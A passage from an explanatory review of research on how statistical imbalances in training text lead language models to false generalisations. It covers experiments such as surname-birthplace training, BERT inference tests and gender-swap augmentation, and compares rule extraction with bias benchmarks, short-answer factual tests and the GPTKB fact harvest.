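The largest model has more than 17 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its average rate is only 4.8 percentage points higher. The difference is larger at 10:1, where the rates have more room to rise, though the 1B model doesn't fit the trend. Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret because the models also differ in their original training. Llama 2 and Mistral both have about 7 billion parameters, but their rates for the time questions at 10:1 were 45.7% and 36.6%.

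*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall improves with model size and with how often the topic appears in the training text. A larger model may recall more rare facts overall and still be more likely than a smaller one to answer wrongly when a rare fact closely resembles a frequent one.

### Surnames that predict birthplaces

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) came closer to the ideal experiment. They invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on texts describing 10,000 of these people, using 50 templates per person.

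The researchers varied only how strongly a surname predicted an attribute. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute assigned to their surname, and otherwise a random one. At ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the attribute. At ρ = 0.9, the rule "X has this surname ⇒ X was born in this city" has more than 90% confidence, yet every sentence in the training text is still true of the invented people.

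Next, Wang and colleagues trained the models to answer questions, and to answer "I don't know" when asked about people who were not in the text. As ρ rose, the models refused less often and gave more wrong answers that matched the surname. They also became less accurate about people who were in the text. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. Several methods for detecting false answers, including ones that rely on the model's confidence, also became much less reliable as ρ rose.

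This is strong evidence that a statistical association in the text can cause a false generalisation, because the templates and the number of people stayed the same. The questions about unknown people also resemble the test with invented names proposed for the politician rule. But Wang and colleagues did not extract rules from the models. Also, guessing from the surname is a good strategy in their artificial world at ρ = 0.9, because it fails for fewer than one person in ten. The politician rule would be wrong far more often, even in a text where 40% of the politicians are founders.

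The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models. They measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, as a share of the articles that mention either. When the overlap was greater, the models were more confident and gave the same answer more consistently, including when it was wrong. Nobody changed the training text of these models, so this part of the study shows only a correlation.

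### Does the model learn a rule?

A person who believes that birds can fly and then learns that robins are birds can conclude that robins can fly. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested whether BERT does something similar during pretraining.

They trained BERT from scratch for a million steps and saved a copy every 50,000 steps. For each copy, they inserted 20 premises, such as "birds can fly", into a batch of ordinary training text and updated the model once. They then measured how much the update changed the probability of a consequence, such as "fly" in "robins can ___":

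change = log p(consequence after the update) − log p(consequence before the update)

As a control, they measured the same change for a word that fits a related category, such as "swim" for fish. If BERT had learned to draw the inference, "fly" should gain more than "swim", and the gap should widen as training progressed.

Over 711 examples, the correct word gained no more than the control by the end of pretraining. When the inserted premise was "robins are birds", the control often gained more. BERT did come to prefer the correct words during ordinary training, so Porada and colleagues conclude that it learned this from words that occur together, not by reasoning from general statements.

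The test was demanding because a single update may be too small to change related knowledge. It also covered only one type of inference. The same BERT model reached 89% accuracy on a version of the task after training on labelled examples, so it could learn to draw such inferences when trained to do so.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that larger models can extend a pattern from examples. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people. For example, the text might say that several people who live in France write code in Python, and that Raul lives in France. They then tested whether the model would predict that Raul uses Python. The text gave the second fact, such as the programming language, for only a fifth of the people, in some cases just four people per pattern.

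The researchers ranked ten possible answers by probability, with the most probable ranked 0. Random ranking would give the expected answer an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only the type of answer, such as a type of music, would average 2. For an invented link between sports and music, the five models averaged between 0.17 and 1.28, so they had clearly learned the pattern. For a link between professions and colours, the averages were 0.82 to 1.84, and some of those are barely better than the average from learning only the type of answer. For the link between countries and programming languages, Qwen 2's average rank was above 2, which is worse than that average.

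"Rule" is therefore a fair word for a regularity in a model's answers, but it can mislead if it suggests that the model stores a general statement and reasons from it. The politician rule may consist of many associations between politicians' names and phrases about founding. If Porada and colleagues are right, adding the sentence "Most politicians have never founded anything" to BERT's training text would do little to correct the error, and adding examples of such politicians should work better.

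### Repairing the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence that mentions a man or a woman, with the gender swapped. If the original text contains "She is a nurse", the new corpus also contains "He is a nurse". A model trained on the new corpus should lose associations that come from an imbalance between men and women in the original text.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested this by training small BERT-like models from scratch on about 100 million words. Male terms made up 2.07% of the original corpus and female terms 1.03%. Adding sentences to balance the two made the corpus about 59% larger, so a change in the model could have come from the repetition rather than the balance. They also trained a model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates, and compared the models after equal numbers of training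 steps.

The gender-swapped text clearly reduced stereotyped choices on two standard tests, while the random duplicates reduced them only a little. Both slowed the model's language learning. The results were similar across four random starting points. This is good evidence that the balance of the text influences the bias, although swapping pronouns changes both how often women appear and what the text associates with them.

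Nadkarni and colleagues saw a similar effect when they swapped pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped occupations. They asked OLMo 2 which of two people a pronoun referred to, as in a sentence about a developer and a designer. The model had been more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype, and retraining on the edited text narrowed this gap for both male and female stereotypes. But the edits covered only a short stretch near the start of training, and later training text could restore the bias.

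Another experiment by Trhlik and colleagues suggests that imbalance is not the only cause of the bias. Deleting toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, reduced bias far more than deleting the same number of other sentences. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely had little effect. The researchers suggest that the rewriting may have introduced that model's biases. Deletion may also have worked partly because it changed how often the text mentions certain groups, which rewriting would mostly preserve.

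Other results don't fit a simple account of imbalance well. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that speech translation models did not consistently choose the gender that was more common for each term in their training data. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a version trained further on Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers expected Latxa to make fewer gendered associations between people and jobs, but it made stronger ones. The comparison can't show why, because the two models differ in far more than the share of men and women in their training text.

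Correcting an imbalance in the training text can also replace one error with another. If a corpus presents every occupation as half male and half female, a model trained on it will understate the share of women among nurses.

Mentions of founders are harder to rebalance than pronouns, because changing "founded the party" to "joined the party" would often make a true sentence false. A researcher would instead have to add real sentences about other politicians or remove some about founders.

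### Repairing the answer instead

Zhang and colleagues also developed CoDA, a method that changes how a trained model chooses its words without changing the model. It removes one word from the prompt at a time and checks how much the predictions change. If they hardly change, the model was probably ignoring that word. CoDA then favours answers that the word makes more likely:

score = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the word)

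Suppose a user asks a model for a famous African researcher in machine learning. The model gives Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, a probability of 0.30, and an African researcher 0.10. Without the word "African" in the prompt, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.02. Bengio's score is log(0.30/0.40), or −0.29, and the African researcher's is log(0.10/0.02), or 1.61. CoDA therefore chooses the African researcher, although the model gave that answer a lower probability.

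CoDA raised Llama 2's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about the time of an event. It lowered accuracy by one to two points on two of five general tests, and made little difference or helped slightly on the other three.

The gain suggests that the model had often learned the rare fact but the frequent one was suppressing it. In such cases, adding more text about the rare fact may not be the only remedy. But more than a third of the answers were still wrong, and CoDA can't recover a fact the model never learned. If BART learned nothing about a backbencher, removing the name from the prompt will hardly change its predictions, leaving CoDA little to amplify.

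### Testing the politician rule itself

The overshadowing and surname experiments show that an imbalance is enough to produce false generalisations, even when every statement in the training text is true within the experiment. They don't show that an imbalance produced the politician rule. The stilted premise or Orion's choice of famous pairs could also have produced it, and nobody has changed the training text of BART or Orion to find out.

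The further training that turned BART into Orion is the easiest place to start. A researcher could begin with the original BART each time, vary the founders' share in the selected sentences, and run Orion on the resulting models. If the rule became stronger as the share rose, the mix at this stage would be at least part of the cause. If the rule was equally strong at every share, the researcher would have to look at BART's original corpus or the extraction method.

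Testing the original corpus requires pretraining a model, which would be practical with a small one. One of Trhlik and colleagues' runs takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Training four models on each of five mixes of politicians would therefore take about 600 hours. The labelled Wikipedia that Gottesman and colleagues built could help sort the sentences by type of politician. A small BERT-like model could not write phrases as Orion requires, so the researcher would instead compare the probabilities of "founder and president" and a few fixed alternatives. The researcher would then need to check any positive result in a model the size of BART.

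## How rule extraction compares with bias tests and factual audits

Two errors show how rule extraction differs from the established ways of finding errors in language models. The pronoun experiments found the rule "nurses are women" in BERT and RoBERTa. This rule turns a real majority into a universal claim and matches a familiar stereotype, so a tester would think to look for it. The rule "politicians are founders and presidents" is odder and inoffensive, and it's hard to imagine anyone writing a test for it before seeing it.

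### Bias tests

CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, consists of about 1,500 pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair differ in the group they mention, and one fits a stereotype better. An invented pair for nurses would be "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". The tester hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and adds up the log probabilities that a masked model gives to the hidden words:

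score(S) = Σ log P(u | rest of S)

The sum includes only the shared words u, not "she" or "he", so a pronoun can't raise the score just by being common. For the nurse pair, which sentence scores higher depends mainly on whether "nurse" is more probable after "she" or after "he". The model's overall result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50%.

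As in the yes-or-no pronoun questions, a slight preference for the female nurse counts as much as an overwhelming one. The 50% target also isn't adjusted for the actual share of nurses who are women.

StereoSet, by Nadeem and colleagues, offers a stereotyped completion, one that contradicts the stereotype, and a meaningless one. Its language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The overall score combines them:

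icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 90 × 40/50, or 72. Multiplying by the lms prevents a model that chooses at random from getting a full score.

BBQ, by Parrish and colleagues, uses questions. A typical item might mention a man and a woman talking in a hospital and ask which of them is the nurse. The right answer is that the text doesn't tell. Another version adds a sentence that settles the matter. The bias score is

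s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

In the version without enough information, testers multiply s by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" 80 times out of 100, names the woman 15 times and names the man 5 times. Then s is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and the final score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The version with the extra sentence is especially useful for studying over-generalisation, because a model that still names the woman when the text identifies the man as the nurse has applied the rule to a stated exception.

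All three tests could detect the nurse error, though only as a small part of a total, but they would miss the politician error because the test makers included only stereotypes they already knew about.

The items in bias tests can be faulty. In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues examined CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and two tests of how models resolve pronouns. They found that it was often unclear which stereotype an item was meant to measure, or why that stereotype would be harmful. In some pairs, the sentences differed in more than the group they mentioned, and other pairs contained grammatical mistakes. A model's preference on a faulty pair still counts towards its total, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much of it comes from faulty items.

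Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues (2024), in *FAIRBELIEF*, let the model complete the sentence instead. They combined subjects such as "The girl" with phrases such as "dreams of being a", collected each model's 100 most likely completions, and looked them up in a lexicon of hurtful expressions. The measure, called HONEST, is

HONEST = hurtful completions / (number of templates × completions per template)

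Scores for the 21 models, now several generations old, ranged from 0.017 for a small version of BERT to 0.257 for Vicuna 7B, so about a quarter of Vicuna's completions were in the lexicon. Completions about women were hurtful more often than those about men.

Three versions of BART were among the four models with the lowest HONEST scores. Yet the politician rule came from BART, which could call every politician a founder without changing its score. The score would also leave out the nurse error unless "nurse" was in the lexicon. Free completions can reveal things the tester didn't expect, but HONEST counts only those that match its lexicon.

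### Short questions with an answer key

Factual tests began with LAMA, a test set by Petroni and colleagues with single-word answers. KAMEL, which Kalo and Fichtel published in 2022, added longer names, numbers and dates, and questions with several right answers. Models that did well on LAMA did much worse on KAMEL.

Current tests ask ordinary questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that were difficult for the models of the time. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced it to 1,000 by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. One question asks where the biologist David Hibbett got a bachelor's degree. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

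F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and b is the share of its attempts that are correct.

A model can get a higher score on this measure while giving more wrong answers, the errors an auditor is looking for. GPT-4.1 attempted nearly every question and scored 39.9, while Claude Opus 4 attempted about a third and scored 28.3. However, GPT-4.1 answered about 60% of all questions wrong, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.

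Scores have risen since then. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports accuracy on SimpleQA Verified of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A 2026 table by DeepSeek gives 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% for GPT-5.4.

Some of these differences may come from how willing the models are to guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, and refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. This instruction makes sense for measuring how much a model has stored, but it is less helpful for studying beliefs, because a guess made under instruction is poor evidence that the model consistently favours the answer.

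Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* covers newer models and takes the opposite approach, using an index that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the index, with 44 on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, so wrong answers are still easy to find.

To find a rule in a list of wrong answers, a tester would have to notice that several mistakes follow the same pattern. The design of SimpleQA Verified makes this harder. The original SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and Haas and colleagues removed most questions of this kind because near-duplicates distort an overall score. But an auditor would need many such questions to find out whether a model misdates these places consistently.

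The politician rule also produces errors about people who founded nothing, and a test made of positive facts has no natural question about them. For example, "Which organisation did this backbencher found?" has no correct answer to put in the key. The nurse error could affect a few answers, such as when a model names a woman but the correct answer is a male nurse, but the tester would see only isolated mistakes.

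Factual tests do give some information about the training text. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, which models have probably seen during training, so a wrong answer is unlikely to mean that the fact was missing from the corpus. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the corpus describes too many founders.

### Collecting the facts a model produces

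Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, objected that every such test covers only topics its makers thought of. They built GPTKB, a database of facts from GPT-4o-mini's own output. They first asked the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush in the form subject, relation, object. The model then picked out the named entities among the objects, such as MIT, and supplied facts about each of those. After ten rounds, they had 101 million facts about 2.9 million entities. The run took 27 hours, and the project cost about $3,500 including trials.

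A model may write "instanceOf" in one fact and "isA" in another. A program therefore merged relations with similar names.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the process with GPT-4.1. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 and yielded 100 million facts about 6.1 million entities. To check a sample of 1,000 facts, they searched the web for each fact's subject and object and had a Llama model judge the fact from the results. The model rated 75.5% as true, 5% as plausible and 19.5% as false. A separate check of 100 facts by hand found 75% true and 14% false.

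Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, contrast this database's accuracy of 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, and conclude that common benchmarks make the model look more accurate than it is. But MMLU is multiple choice, and on SimpleQA Verified the same model got only 39.8% right. The choice of questions explains much of this spread. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard, whereas in GPTKB the model could pick facts it was likely to know.

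In politics, 27.3% of the facts were false, the highest error rate of the seven areas compared, and none were merely plausible. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model mirrors the polarisation of political discourse. But the percentages match 8 true and 3 false facts, so the sample may have been as small as 11.

Ghosh and colleagues also collected 50 facts that they could not verify and sorted them by hand. In 32, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. For example, the model listed William McKinley as the current representative of an Ohio district, but he had represented a different Ohio district in the 19th century. Nine facts had subjects that were ambiguous, obscure or non-existent. The other nine had dubious relations, probably because the program had merged relations that didn't belong together, which is an error in the method and not in GPT-4.1.

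The facts are also inconsistent. If Ana is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Ana, but in the first GPTKB only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse facts appeared in both directions. In version 1.5, the share was 16%. Incomplete collection is only part of the reason. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 incomplete pairs, it gave the expected name in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and invented an answer in the rest.

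Repeating a question also changes which facts the model gives. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs it gave about 21 facts, and in another 32 it gave about 38. The 52 shorter answers contained 79 different facts, although some were paraphrases of each other, so a single short answer included only about a quarter of them. A database built by asking about each entity once records one sample of what the model might have produced.

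### What the harvest shows about nurses and politicians

GPTKB v1.5 contains 1,541 statements about the gender of nurses, with 39.5 women for every man, or 97.5% women. If the true share were 90%, the model's odds that a nurse is a woman would be about 4.4 times too high. The rules from the pronoun experiments could not provide such an estimate.

The figure for politicians is stranger, at 3.12 women for every man. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the high numbers of women in several professions to deliberate efforts to reduce gender bias in the model. Another possible reason is selective mention of gender, since only about 22% of the people in the database have a recorded gender. If GPT-4.1 states a politician's gender more often when the politician is a woman, the ratio reflects that habit, much like reporting bias in human writing. The nurse figure has the same weakness, so the factor of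 4.4 is only a rough guide.

Even the name of a category can change the result. The database has 1.31 women per man in the class "person" but 0.88 in the class "human".

None of the papers on GPTKB reports mining rules from it, although a miner such as AMIE takes facts in this form. Under AMIE's assumption of partial completeness, people without a recorded gender are left out of the calculation. Based on the gender figures, the rule "X is a politician ⇒ X is female" would then have a confidence of 3.12/4.12, or about 76%. This could come entirely from selective mention of gender rather than from a false belief about politicians. To check, an auditor would have to ask the model for the gender of each politician on a fixed list.

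Counting founders among the politicians in GPTKB would be an easy way to look for the politician rule in GPT-4.1. But merged relations make this count unreliable too, because the program combined "founder" with "founder of". "Apple, founder, Steve Jobs" and "Steve Jobs, founder of, Apple" are both true, but once they share a relation name, the database no longer distinguishes the founder from the company. The auditor would need the original relation names, and would also have to account for how well known each politician is. The first GPTKB was built by prompting for more facts about more popular entities, which gives a well-known politician more chances to be listed as a founder than an obscure one.

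Even so, mining rules from harvested facts has clear advantages over Orion. The facts come from the released model without retraining, and an auditor can inspect every example behind a rule.

A harvest can also give clues about the training text. Americans account for 31.5% of the nationalities in GPTKB v1.5, compared with 4.3% of the world's population. Dates from the 18th century cluster in 1753 and 1758, when Linnaeus published works that became the starting points for the scientific names of plants and animals, a pattern nobody would have written a test for. The cluster suggests that GPT-4.1 learned from many short entries about species, which are also a plausible source of the moths in Orion's output. But OpenAI has not published the corpus, so Ghosh and colleagues could not check such explanations against it.

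### Tests of concepts and behaviour

COPEN (Peng et al., 2022) comes closer to rules because it tests what models know about classes. Its tasks include judging which entities belong to similar concepts and whether a property holds for a concept. "Politicians found organisations" would fit the second task. But people have to choose the properties and label the answers, so COPEN would reveal the politician error only if someone had already thought to test for it.

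CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) tests a model's behaviour with templates that the tester writes and fills with many names. Some tests have a fixed correct answer, some check that an irrelevant change leaves the answer the same, and others check that a relevant change moves it in the expected direction. Each test produces a failure rate. For the nurse error, a tester could state that a particular man is a nurse and check whether the model still writes "she". For the politician error, the tester could replace a founder with a politician who founded nothing and check whether "founder and president" becomes less probable.

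CheckList works well for confirming an extracted rule. The rule provides the template and the class of names, and the failure rate shows how often the model's output fits the rule.

### The methods side by side

| | Bias tests | Short-answer tests | Harvesting | Concept and behaviour tests | Rule extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of finding | Preference for a stereotype | Wrong answer | Stated fact | Failure on a concept or skill | General rule |
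| Who chooses the questions | Test makers | Test makers | The model, from a starting name | Test makers | Researcher sets premises or vocabulary; model or algorithm supplies cases |
| Answer key | Labels for stereotyped answers | Essential | Needed only to check facts | Usually needed | Needed only to judge rules |
| Cost | Low once the items exist | Low to run, high to build | $14,136 for GPT-4.1 | Low per template | From minutes of queries to retraining on millions of sentences |
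| Unexpected errors | Rare | Single facts | Many, but someone has to find them | Few | Possible within the premises or vocabulary |
| Evidence about the corpus | Almost none | Slight | Hints about its mix | Almost none | Suggests which types to count |

The last row gives the strongest argument for extracting rules. A researcher can see from the politician rule what to count in the training text, namely the share of founders among the politicians, whereas a bias score of 60 or a factual accuracy of 45% doesn't indicate anything specific to look for. The explanation may still be wrong, but the researcher can test it. A rule also predicts further errors that no answer key covers.

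These advantages depend on the rule being real, and the older methods' findings are often more reliable. People rejected about half of Orion's rules, and nobody has measured how many of the rest describe BART. By contrast, an answer marked wrong in SimpleQA Verified is usually wrong. Its 1,000 questions also give a fairly precise score, within about three percentage points for a model scoring near 50%. A fixed test is also better for tracking whether a model is improving, since two models, or two versions of one model, can answer the same questions. Two lists of extracted rules may differ because the models proposed different examples.

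Rule extraction also adds little if the auditor already suspects a particular error. For the nurse error, comparing the probabilities of the two pronouns directly is quicker and more informative, unless the auditor wants to know how occupation combines with period or place.

The politician rule is the stronger argument for rule extraction, because a tester working from a list of known harms or true facts would not have found it. Such a rule is most useful to an auditor when the training text is open, because the auditor can then count relevant examples in the text and run an experiment.
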